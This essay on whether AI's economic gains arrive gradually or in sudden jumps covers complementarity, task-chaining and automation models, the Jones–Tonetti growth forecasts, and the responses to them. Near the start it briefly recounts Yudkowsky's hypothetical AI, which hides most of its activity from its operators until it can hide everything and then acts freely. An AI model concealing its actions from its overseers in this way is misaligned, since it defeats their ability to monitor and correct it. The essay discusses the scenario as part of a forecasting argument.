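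He also denies that a system with 95 percent of the technology should have 95 percent of the impact, or even 10 percent. He asks which cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. His other example is an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but a small improvement that lets it hide everything frees it to act and completely changes its behaviour.

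Network effects might explain Bitcoin, and Yudkowsky picks his cases as freely as he accuses Christiano of doing. But his cases are enough to show that a slightly worse precursor can have a much smaller effect, and Christiano's argument depends on the effect being only slightly smaller.

His remaining reason is that regulation and slow institutions keep technology from being used. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and bureaucracy takes the rest of the time. If trials and approval take 300 days, designing the vaccine in an hour saves less than a third of a percent of the total time. He expects that AI will be able to drive cars but won't be allowed on the roads. He grants that a perfect translator might earn a lot of money, but says it wouldn't remove the barriers to trade and migration that have nothing to do with language. And if governments wanted to double GDP,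 he argues, they could already open their borders and let people build houses.

Yudkowsky thinks world output tends to return to its trend after most disturbances. Astral Codex Ten points out that British GDP looks like a smooth exponential curve even through the Industrial Revolution, and counts this in favour of gradual change. But the curve also fits Yudkowsky's view, because if output stayed smooth through such an upheaval, it may be a poor way to detect the next one.

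Some of these reasons don't depend on complementarity between tasks. Even in an economy where any task could easily replace any other, there would still be thresholds, and an AI might still wait until it could hide everything. An AI design that lacks one crucial idea may be as useless as an engine without pistons, but the complements in that case are parts of the AI rather than tasks in the economy.

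Only some regulation is a bottleneck in the sense used in this argument. Approving a vaccine is a step in getting it to patients, so a slow regulator limits how quickly they receive it. A law against building houses stops people and machines alike. It is not a task that anyone could do faster, and automating the rest of the building trade would not change its effect.

A few years of rapid AI progress with ordinary growth would therefore fit both accounts. They differ on what should happen when an industry automates its last human task. If complementarity was holding the industry back, its output should jump or its prices should fall sharply, even if the AI is harmless and obeys every regulation. Yudkowsky's account predicts no such jump, and the first clear sign in economic data might come too late to act on.

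## Why firms may adopt automation in bundles: three models

Complementarity can produce a sudden gain when machines take over the last human task. It can also lead a firm to turn down a tool that automates a single task and later adopt several such tools at once, so that its gains arrive in lumps while people still do part of the work. In 2026, economists published three models of this, in which the lumps come from a worker's limited time, what workers learn on the job, and the effort of checking what an AI has done.

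### More time for the remaining tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, take Kremer's O-ring function, in which the qualities of all tasks multiply, and apply it to the tasks of one worker. The worker has h hours to spread over n tasks. The quality of each task is the number of hours it gets multiplied by a, the worker's productivity. The firm can also rent a machine for a task at cost r. The machine does the task at a fixed quality θ, and the worker no longer spends any time on it. From the account of the model in Imas, output with machines on k of the n tasks is

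Y = θ^k · (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

The first factor is the machines' work. The second is the worker's, which includes what Gans and Goldfarb call the focus effect. A worker with fewer tasks spends more time on each and does it better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can prepare better for a difficult negotiation.

Suppose a consultant spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks: research, analysis, slides and client meetings. Ten hours' work on a task has a quality of 1, and the week's output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If machines take over the analysis and slides at the same quality, the consultant can spend twenty hours each on research and meetings. The quality of those two tasks doubles, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Even if the machines were only half as good as the consultant,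 output would stay at 1.

Suppose the original week's work sells for $1,000 and each machine costs $1,500 a week. The table shows what the firm has left after paying for the machines but before paying the consultant.

| Machine quality θ | No machines | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1,000 | $630 | $240 | −$1,580 |
| 1.05 | $1,000 | $990 | $1,410 | $130 |
| 1.3 | $1,000 | $1,580 | $3,760 | $4,290 |

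At a machine quality of 0.9, the firm rents no machines. At 1.05, renting one machine would lose the firm $10, but renting two would gain it $410. The firm therefore goes straight from none to two, even though machine quality may have improved smoothly. Because the qualities multiply, each machine makes the other more valuable. The first adds about $1,490 to sales and the second about $1,920.

The consultant can also gain, since the firm and the consultant can divide the extra $410. Gans adds that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a realistic prospect. The consultant's work may be worth more than ever, but the firm could then automate it instead of paying the consultant.

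Adoption can jump suddenly without a sudden economic gain. When the machines' quality reaches 1, the firm switches from using none to using two. Its sales rise from $1,000 to $4,000, but the extra $3,000 pays for the machines, so it still has $1,000 left. If the machines cost $3,000 to build and run, the economy is no better off at that moment. If they are software that costs almost nothing to copy, most of the $3,000 is profit for the developer, and the value of total output jumps.

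The focus effect gives firms a reason to wait and then automate several tasks together, but its gains come while people still have work to do, which is nearly the opposite of back-loaded value. With machines of quality 1, the consultant's output is 4 when two or three tasks are automated, but falls back to 1 if a machine takes the fourth. By then the consultant is spending all forty hours on that one task, so a machine would need a quality of 4 to match the consultant's work.

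But the formula covers only one job, and a firm can duplicate a fully automated job without hiring anyone. Four machines of quality 1.6 would produce $6,550 worth of work a week for $6,000 in rent. The firm would earn far more per job by keeping the consultant and renting three machines, but it could run a thousand sets of four machines with no consultants. If consultants are scarce and clients plentiful, the gain from automating the last task could still be the largest.

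The early gains also depend on how much the quality of people's work improves when they have more time. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality, while in Kremer's model quality cannot rise above perfect. So in Kremer's model, if the consultant's research and meetings are already at 90 percent of perfect quality, extra time for both can raise output by at most 23 percent.

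*Automation Enables Specialization* reports some field evidence for this kind of effect, from an experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer over the payments. The researchers rotated them between the normal job and one in which they only scanned, and scanning productivity was over 10 percent higher in the narrower job. The paper's explanation is that working hard at one task makes the other more tiring. This gain from removing a task is much smaller than the doubling in the consultant example.

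Firms may also try harder to automate the last task than the ones before it. Imas imagines a tool that costs $10 million to install. The firm saves a worker's whole wage if the tool automates the only task the worker still does, but it still needs the worker if nineteen other tasks remain. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that people in such jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. In the consultant example, this loss could be abrupt for the worker without a comparable jump in output.

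### What workers learn from the tasks they give up

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the consultant loses nothing by handing over the analysis. In practice, the consultant may learn about the client's business by doing the analysis, and the meetings may go worse without that knowledge.

In the model in *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026), doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. This may be why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of buying each task separately. Trammell calls a cluster of closely related tasks a workflow. When machines become able to do the first few tasks in a workflow, output barely changes, because workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more, because workers no longer need the practice.

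Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* quotes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. Suppose the programmer spends twenty hours a week on each task, and AI takes over the writing. The programmer now has to debug unfamiliar code, at p times the speed of debugging their own, so the same debugging takes 20/p hours.

| Relative speed p | Hours saved when AI writes the code | Further hours saved when AI also debugs |
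|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 |

At half speed, the programmer has no reason to stop writing the code. Unless p is 1, automating the second half of the job saves more than automating the first, so the gains within each workflow are back-loaded even if there are plenty of people to do the remaining tasks. In the solar firm, by contrast, every freed office worker who could mount panels would have raised output immediately.

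The loss may also take time to appear. Experienced programmers who stop writing code don't immediately forget how it works, so a firm could see large savings at first and smaller ones later, as skills fade and new staff arrive who never wrote much code by hand. A short trial with experienced programmers would miss this decline.

As support, Trammell cites an experiment from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Shen and Tamkin (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small assignments with Trio. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

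The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p-value 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points implies. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be chance (p-value 0.391). The score gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and learning from fixing them.

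The results varied with how people used the assistant, although the subgroups were tiny. The four participants who let it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, about as well as the group without AI. These seven behaved much like the workers in Trammell's model, who keep doing a task that a machine could do because they learn from doing it.

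The finding on speed is less certain than the one on learning. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment. Four of the 26 people without AI still ran out of time, while everyone with AI finished, so the average times probably understate AI's advantage.

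The experiment supports Trammell's premise that writing code helps people learn to debug it. But it doesn't measure how much longer debugging takes when AI has written the code, which is what his argument depends on. If quiz scores translated directly into debugging speed, the AI group would debug at about three quarters of the other group's speed. In the forty-hour example, AI that wrote the code would then save 13 hours instead of 20. By this rough guess, lost learning would take away about a third of the early gain rather than all of it. Marginal Revolution cites this line of research as an important reason why growth will take off much more slowly than AI's abilities suggest, but a 35-minute exercise with an unfamiliar library is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

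### Handing over a run of tasks at once

Checking an AI's work takes time, even for someone debugging code they understand perfectly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows how this checking time can lead firms to automate several neighbouring tasks together.

In their model a product requires a series of tasks in a fixed order, and all of them are essential. (They call these steps and use "task" for something larger.) A worker can do a task by hand or ask an AI to do it and check the result. If asking and checking takes t minutes and the AI succeeds with probability q, the worker repeats this until it succeeds, which takes t/q minutes on average. The firm can also let the AI carry out a run of adjacent tasks, a chain, and have the worker check only the final result. For m tasks the expected time is

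t_m / (q₁ · q₂ · … · q_m)

where t_m is the time for asking and checking at the last task. A single check replaces several, but one failure anywhere ruins the whole attempt, as in O-ring production.

One of the paper's examples has three tasks. Reading the times as minutes, they are as follows.

| Task | Time by hand | Time to ask and check once | AI's success rate | Cheapest way to do it alone |
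|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 25, by hand |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 6, by hand |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4, with AI |

If the firm decides on each task separately, it uses AI only for C and needs 35.4 minutes in total. If it gives all three to the AI as a chain, it needs 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. Most attempts fail, mainly because of B, but each failure takes only four minutes of the worker's time. The AI does B even though a person is much better at it, because giving B to a person would break the chain and leave the worker to do A as well, which takes 25 minutes.

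The order of the tasks matters too. In another example, two tasks are fairly easy for AI and two are hard. If easy and hard tasks alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy tasks are next to each other, the firm gives them to AI together, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Two firms with the same tasks and the same AI can therefore automate different amounts of their work because they do the tasks in a different order.

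The model's implications for timing come from what happens as AI improves. Suppose a hard task takes 6 minutes by hand and is followed by an easy one that takes 8. Let α be the AI's general quality. The AI succeeds at the easy task with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. Asking the AI and checking its output together take 4 minutes, whether it does only the easy task or both tasks in a chain.

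| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | both tasks by hand | 14 |
| 0.70 | AI does the easy task | 11.7 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy task | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | AI does both, with one check | 4 |

The firm forms the chain when α reaches about 0.92. The two arrangements take equally long at that point, so the worker's time doesn't drop suddenly, but further increases in α save much more time than before. Raising α by 0.01 saves about 0.05 minutes just before the switch and about 1.3 minutes just after it. The rise from 0.5 to 0.92 saves less than 4 minutes in total, while the rise from 0.92 to 1 saves more than 6.

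In this example, most of the saving comes when AI is nearly perfect. The saving does not depend on removing people entirely, since someone still spends four minutes checking the result even when the AI never fails. A forecaster who counted automated tasks would see the second task automated at 0.92, before most of the saving had occurred.

Long chains look especially good because the paper assumes that a person checking the end of a chain catches every failure and needs no more time than they would to check the last task alone. The paper notes that chains can still be worthwhile if each extra task adds a little checking time. But if people become worse at finding errors in work they didn't do themselves, as Trammell's argument implies, checking the result of a long chain could take much longer. Firms would then form chains later or keep them short.

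Firms can also redraw jobs, a process Demirer and colleagues treat as slower. A broad job requires a worker with many skills, whom the firm pays at a high rate even for simple tasks. Splitting the job creates hand-offs, which take time. AI reduces both the skill a job needs and the effort of hand-offs, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. It does suggest that some savings may arrive well after the first task is automated but before the last, because two partly automated jobs may save little until the firm combines them.

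### Evidence from where people use AI

Demirer and colleagues test their model on two collections of tasks. The first is O*NET, the standard American database of occupations, which lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. O*NET doesn't list the order in which people do the tasks, so the researchers asked GPT-5-mini for a plausible order. The second comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members recorded the order of 13,482 tasks in 525 business processes such as procurement and inventory. To identify the tasks AI already does, the researchers used a 2025 dataset that matches conversations with Anthropic's Claude to O*NET tasks, then applied the same labels to similar tasks in the business processes. By this measure, AI does 13 percent of the O*NET tasks and 4 percent of the business-process tasks.

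As the model predicts, tasks done by AI sit next to each other more often than chance would produce. But the runs are short, averaging 1.45 tasks in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, so most "chains" are single tasks. The researchers compared these runs with 1,000 random rearrangements of the tasks within each occupation or process, and with another 1,000 in which they moved tasks between similar occupations or processes. The observed runs were longer in both comparisons.

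The next test compares similar activities in different occupations. AI is about 11 percentage points more likely to do an activity if it also does the task just before, and the same is true of the task just after. Controlling for differences between groups of occupations or types of activity reduces the effect to 4 to 6 points, and tasks two places away then have no clear effect. The business processes had too few comparable cases for this test.

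Finally, the model predicts that AI will do less of the work when the tasks suited to it are scattered. This pattern appears in the business processes, where an increase of one standard deviation in the paper's index of scattering is associated with a 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviation lower share of tasks done by AI. In O*NET, the estimates range from −0.01 to −0.09 and are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues reported a substantial effect across occupations in February 2026 but no longer find one in their October version. They suggest that the effect shows up where people have recorded the order of the tasks and is harder to detect where a language model has guessed it.

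These results are consistent with the model, but other explanations could also fit them. Neighbouring tasks often resemble each other in ways that broad categories of work don't capture, so AI may do both because it is good at that sort of work. The data also don't show whether the AI passed its result from one task to the next without a human check, and skipping that check is what makes a chain worthwhile. And a person who uses Claude for part of a job isn't necessarily working in a firm that has reorganised production around it. The neighbour effect is the most persuasive finding because it holds in the stricter comparisons, but it is still a correlation.

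### Whether the jumps add up

If all this is right, and every firm quickly doubles its output once it reorganises around AI, growth in total output depends on how long it takes all firms to reorganise. If they do so at an even pace over ten years, total output grows by 10 percent in the first year and by about 5 percent in the last. If they all reorganise within one year, output grows by 100 percent that year. If they take four years, output doubles in four years, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion even though all the growth comes from sudden jumps at individual firms.

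Demirer and colleagues model this averaging more formally. Each firm in their model uses tasks in fixed proportions, but under certain conditions the economy's total output is a smooth CES function of manual labour, labour that checks AI, and capital, with σ below 1. No firm replaces one kind of labour with the other. But firms differ in how well they can use AI, so when checking becomes cheaper relative to manual work, AI becomes worthwhile for a few more of them, and the economy's mix changes gradually.

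This proves only that jagged firms can add up to a smooth economy. The paper derives the exact distribution of firms that produces the CES form, and real firms may be distributed differently. It also assumes that all firms organise their work the same way. If better AI made another arrangement cheaper for all of them, they would presumably switch together, and the smooth function would change.

Gans and Goldfarb's results concern a single worker's tasks, so they don't imply that different jobs will switch at the same time. In their formula, the switching point depends on the number of tasks, the cost of machines and the quality of human work, all of which vary from job to job.

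Whether these jumps are visible in overall growth depends on how widely firms' switching points are spread compared with how fast AI improves. In the two-task example, the firm forms its chain at a quality of 0.92, but other firms might do so anywhere between 0.80 and 0.99. If AI takes ten years to cross that range, the jumps blend into ordinary-looking growth, whereas they nearly coincide if it takes one year. Many firms rent the same few AI systems, so an improvement can reach all of them within days, unlike improvements to steam engines. Firms still need time to respond, though, and some will be slow.

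Firms' decisions to automate may also affect one another. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), firms choose between AI that assists people and AI that works unattended, and the better choice for each firm depends on how many others have chosen the same type. If the share of firms that keep people falls below a threshold, each remaining one switches to unattended AI at its next opportunity. Better unattended AI raises the threshold, so a small improvement can start a cascade that continues even if AI stops improving.

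The cascade takes time. Suppose 70 percent of firms use AI to assist people, and the threshold rises from 60 to 75 percent. If firms reconsider their plans every two years on average, the share using AI to assist people falls to about 26 percent after two years and 6 percent after five. The model explains why firms might all move in the same direction, but their speed depends on how often they can change their plans. The model concerns how firms automate, and a rapid switch to unattended work need not raise total output.

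Trammell gives a reason why gains could accelerate at a larger scale even without a cascade. Machines may learn from experience as people do, but across a wider range of tasks than any one person could handle. A system that writes software and also answers customers' complaints could learn from the complaints where the software fails. Automating two jobs would then add more than twice as much as automating one, and adding up many jobs would make the gains more back-loaded instead of smoothing them out.

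However, learning across tasks doesn't guarantee that full automation will come quickly. In *Data-Driven Automation*, data from one task can also help machines with others, yet humans are still left with a long tail of tasks. Trammell's large gains at scale would come only as fast as machines could take over those tasks, unless the economy could do well without them.

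## The case that the remaining human tasks keep growth slow

If machines take over the last tasks slowly, growth rises gradually for decades, without an early boom or a jump soon afterwards. Meanwhile, people keep doing a shrinking set of tasks on which everything else depends. Jones and Tonetti have worked out this view in the most detail.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that anyone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might have expected faster growth.

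Aghion and colleagues asked in 2019 whether AI could fit into this steady record. They treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that is at least 200 years old and runs from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. Growth can still explode in their model if machines do every task in both production and research, but they take the pace of automation as given. Jones (2025) adds a gloomier reading, which he calls the Red Queen theory, in which the economy has to run faster and faster just to keep growing at 2 percent. Under this theory, AI might be the next great invention that keeps growth from slowing.

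Jones and Tonetti add an estimate of how fast automation has actually gone, and a model in which its future pace depends on research.

### What unlimited software would be worth

With the CES function, we can calculate how much richer a country would be if it had unlimited amounts of everything that software now does.

1. In that function, Y^ρ is a sum with one term for each task. Let A be the part of the sum that comes from the tasks AI will take over, and B the rest, so Y^ρ = A + B.
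2. In a competitive market, a group of tasks has the same share of total spending as it has of this sum. If the tasks in A have a cost share of s, then B = (1 − s) · Y^ρ.
3. AI now does the tasks in A in unlimited amounts. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, and an infinitely large number raised to a negative power is zero, so A disappears.
4. The new output Y′ therefore satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s) · Y^ρ.
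5. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti used in March 2026, it would raise output by 0.9 percent.

They also consider a much more ambitious case, in which cognitive work becomes unlimited. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by just under 19 percent (they give 18), which is about nine years of ordinary growth.

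| Cost share of the tasks AI does without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The result depends on the value of σ, which economists dispute. The formula also assumes that the other tasks keep the same labour and capital, so it omits anything that freed workers could add by moving to them. It counts only what software does today. Software that took over an accountant's work would belong in a lower row of the table.

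Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from Jones's published essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The table gives that result for a σ of 0.2. The larger cost share raises the gain, and the lower σ reduces it by almost as much.

The newest version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (23 November 2026), also seems to use the lower value, σ = 0.2. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two of its results. Output rises by less than 1 percent if machines become ten times as productive at tasks worth 1 percent of GDP, but immediately falls by 68 percent if they become a tenth as productive. The CES function gives a 68 percent fall when σ is 0.2, but only 39 percent when σ is 0.3.

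The 68 percent fall applies only before anyone finds a way round the failure. Firms often find one, though with some loss. When the system that calculates aircraft weight and balance failed at Delta in November 2026, crews used manual workarounds and more than 1,000 flights were late. Still, the asymmetry is a reason to expect AI to cause trouble before it brings prosperity. Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks even as they slow the benefits, for instance if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

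### What automation did for past growth

According to Jones and Tonetti, automation made people richer because machines kept taking over new tasks, even if unlimited amounts of some tasks add little to output.

To show this, they needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical office records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature for estimates. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what fraction of each task firms had automated at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers.

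By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and in their January version they described the use of ChatGPT as the key weak link in their results.

Their growth accounting then divides TFP growth, the part of output growth that more capital and labour don't explain, as follows:

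TFP growth = g₀ + s_K · (g_K − g_L)

Here g_K and g_L are the rates at which machines and people get better at their tasks, and s_K is capital's share of income. The baseline g₀ combines g_L with everything else that affects productivity, such as better products.

The formula has no term for the act of automating a task, because firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as a person. A firm that replaces a $100-a-day clerk with a $100-a-day machine saves nothing on the first day. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves much faster than the clerk. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, after twenty years the machine does about twice as much work relative to a clerk as it did at the start.

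The 3.6 percent figure comes from a short calculation. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Some of that growth came from automation leaving people with fewer tasks, so that more labour went into each. This effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or 1.7/0.7, which is about 2.4 percent. Subtracting it leaves −0.1 percent for g₀, the growth in people's productivity at the tasks they kept, which means that productivity barely changed. To illustrate, Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today is at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer than a graduate in 1950. Since TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income on average, machines must have improved much faster, by about 3.6 percent a year.

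The same calculation explains why American capital, measured as a single aggregate in the official data, seems to have become less productive by 1.0 percent a year. In the model, this happens even though every machine is getting better, because each round of automation spreads the machines over more tasks.

In the result most relevant to AI, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, TFP growth in private business up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. TFP would have risen by about 12 percent over those 73 years, instead of the actual 140 percent or so. Because of the Baumol effect, the cost share of the tasks machines already did would have shrunk to almost nothing, so further improvements would hardly have mattered.

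The loss is smaller for individual sectors, partly because most of those calculations don't freeze automation until 1987. It is 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in both retail and software, and 20 percent in computers. In agriculture, where the freeze starts in 1950, the loss is 28 percent.

The estimate that 87 percent of growth would have been lost falls to 57 percent with σ at 0.1. With σ at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning that TFP would have declined. Automation matters a great deal in either case. The result is much more sensitive to the pace of automation, which is based on ChatGPT's judgement of how far firms had automated their work in years like 1957. When Jones and Tonetti halve that pace, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and they report no figure for lost growth. These gaps are lower bounds, so machines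 might still have improved much faster than people, but the accounts would no longer be enough to prove it.

If the estimates are roughly right, machines went from doing a third of the tasks to four fifths of them, and growth did not speed up. People who expect partial automation to bring a visible boom have to explain why it didn't do so before. But the gains weren't concentrated at the end either, which is a problem for the other side of the argument about takeoff. Automation accounted for most of American productivity growth throughout the period, even though people were still doing a fifth of the tasks at the end.

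### Slow and fast futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let the pace of automation depend on research. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas. Ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs, so machines take over more tasks, output rises, and more money goes to research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. It runs more slowly because new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate, and because σ is well below 1.

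The model has two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points.

In the March version, the historical pattern brings growth to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent above what steady 2 percent growth would have produced, which puts the economy about six years ahead of schedule. Nobody looking at the growth figures year by year would notice much. With computer-like progress, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. (Infinite income is what the equations give, and no real economy could get there. It means that growth keeps speeding up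 until the model breaks down.)

The numbers have changed with each version. The table also includes figures from Jones's February 2026 slides, which use the January model, and from his May slides.

| Version | Income above trend in 2040, historical pattern | In 2060 | In 2080 | Growth in 2040, computer-like progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | 55% | not included |
| March | 3% | 13% | 35% | 9.6% |
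| May | 4% | 15% | 38% | 13.0% |

The slow scenario has stayed slow throughout, but the fast one became faster between the March and May versions, with projected income in 2050 rising from 7.4 to 23.5 times its trend.

The dates are less reliable than the shapes of the curves. The simulations start around 2020, and if machines improve as fast as computers have, growth is 4.2 percent a year from the outset. If machines everywhere began to improve at that pace only now, the explosion would come several years later. Jones and Tonetti regard the two futures as extremes and expect something between them.

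Why is even the fast future so slow? The strength of the flywheel depends on a number that they call Φ:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) · (θ_L + θ_K · s*/(1 − s*))

λ measures how much extra research spending speeds up discovery, and φ how existing ideas affect the search for new ones (a negative φ means they make it harder). θ_L and θ_K measure how strongly ideas improve people and machines, and s* is the share of income that capital receives in the long run. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate.

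With λ at 1, φ at −2 and s* at 0.36, the historical pattern gives a Φ of 0.95, just below the threshold. Growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but reaching that rate would take several generations. Computer-like progress gives a Φ of about 2, far above the threshold. The explosion still takes about 40 years because people's slow improvement at the remaining tasks limits the output that funds research.

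### Three endings that look alike for decades

So far this leaves open whether machines ever take over the very last tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

In the first case, machines eventually do everything, capital receives all income, and growth explodes. In the second, people keep 3 percent of the tasks forever. Output still rises a great deal, but growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5 percent a year in the model, and nearly all income goes to labour. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Capital's share of income stays at a little over a third, roughly where it is now, while growth keeps rising.

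With the historical pattern, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. People still did 19 percent of the tasks in 2023, and if that share fell by 1.7 percent a year, it would take over a century to reach 3 percent, though the flywheel shortens the wait somewhat. Until then, it hardly matters whether machines will ever be able to do the last 3 percent, because the other 16 percent are still being automated.

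Balsinde (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, draws the hopeful conclusion that the delay may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and the existential risks of AI before the explosion. In the March version, computer-like progress cuts the delay to about 40 years, which makes this conclusion less comforting.

Like the case that most value arrives with the last tasks, this one holds that growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links, and that a long period of ordinary growth is not evidence against a later explosion. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese edition of his essay, Jones (2026) writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates almost all the weak links. According to its author's note, Jones finished the essay before Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has worked there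 since 30 June 2026.

People who expect a late jump in growth usually imagine AI automating the remaining tasks within a few years, whereas Jones and Tonetti have those tasks automated one by one over decades, with growth picking up gradually. Even their fast scenario would pass Christiano's test. In the May version, income grows about ninefold during the 2040s, doubling roughly every three years, so everyone would see the explosion coming.

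Other economists reach similar conclusions about the near future without relying on this model. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, which would be at least twice the historical rate but far too slow to double the economy in four years.

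### Is there any AI in the model?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds the accounting of past growth very reasonable but doubts that the forecast will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. A growth economist would have recognised every building block of the model ten years ago. Coey was writing about the January version, which included only the historical pattern. The March version answers part of the complaint by adding a computer-like future in which machines improve far faster than before, but it uses the same building blocks.

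One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task at once, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. They would have a strong incentive to do so, since a bottleneck's growing cost share makes each improvement in it worth more. However, firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and by ChatGPT's estimates the pace of automation stayed near 2 percent a year and even slowed a little after 2000. Those estimates already reflect whatever effort firms made to target bottlenecks, so Coey's objection works only if AI makes that effort much more productive than it used to be.

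AI might change λ and φ. Coey asks why they should stay the same when AI can find and combine earlier research for scientists and help them choose what to try next. Under the formula for Φ, if φ rose from −2 to −1, so that old ideas got in the way less, Φ in the historical pattern would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then explode in the future that Jones and Tonetti present as the slow one. A modest change in φ, which is uncertain, is therefore enough to change the long-run outcome, although the explosion could still take many decades, since it takes about four when Φ is 2.

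Coey also points out that the model has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI that improves AI, and that it has no digital workers, meaning AI systems that firms can multiply by investing in them. Adding digital workers would change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already count a machine that does a human task as capital, and a digital worker is a machine that can do many such tasks. It would relieve the shortage of human labour only in the tasks it could do, and the original question is whether it could do all of them.

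Finally, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task in the model, so better computers never make people better at the tasks they still do. If people and AI do the bottleneck tasks together, progress in AI could ease the bottlenecks without replacing anyone. The finding that people barely improved at their tasks after 1950 is evidence against a large effect of this kind in the past. But that finding partly follows from how the model defines a task, because any step that a computer takes over counts as the computer's work. Coey doesn't offer a rival model, and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

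Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts more of the model but disputes the dates. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of AI that learns across many tasks. AI systems can also complete longer and longer tasks without help. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. Humans would then no longer be the weak links in anything that growth requires, including most of Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building.

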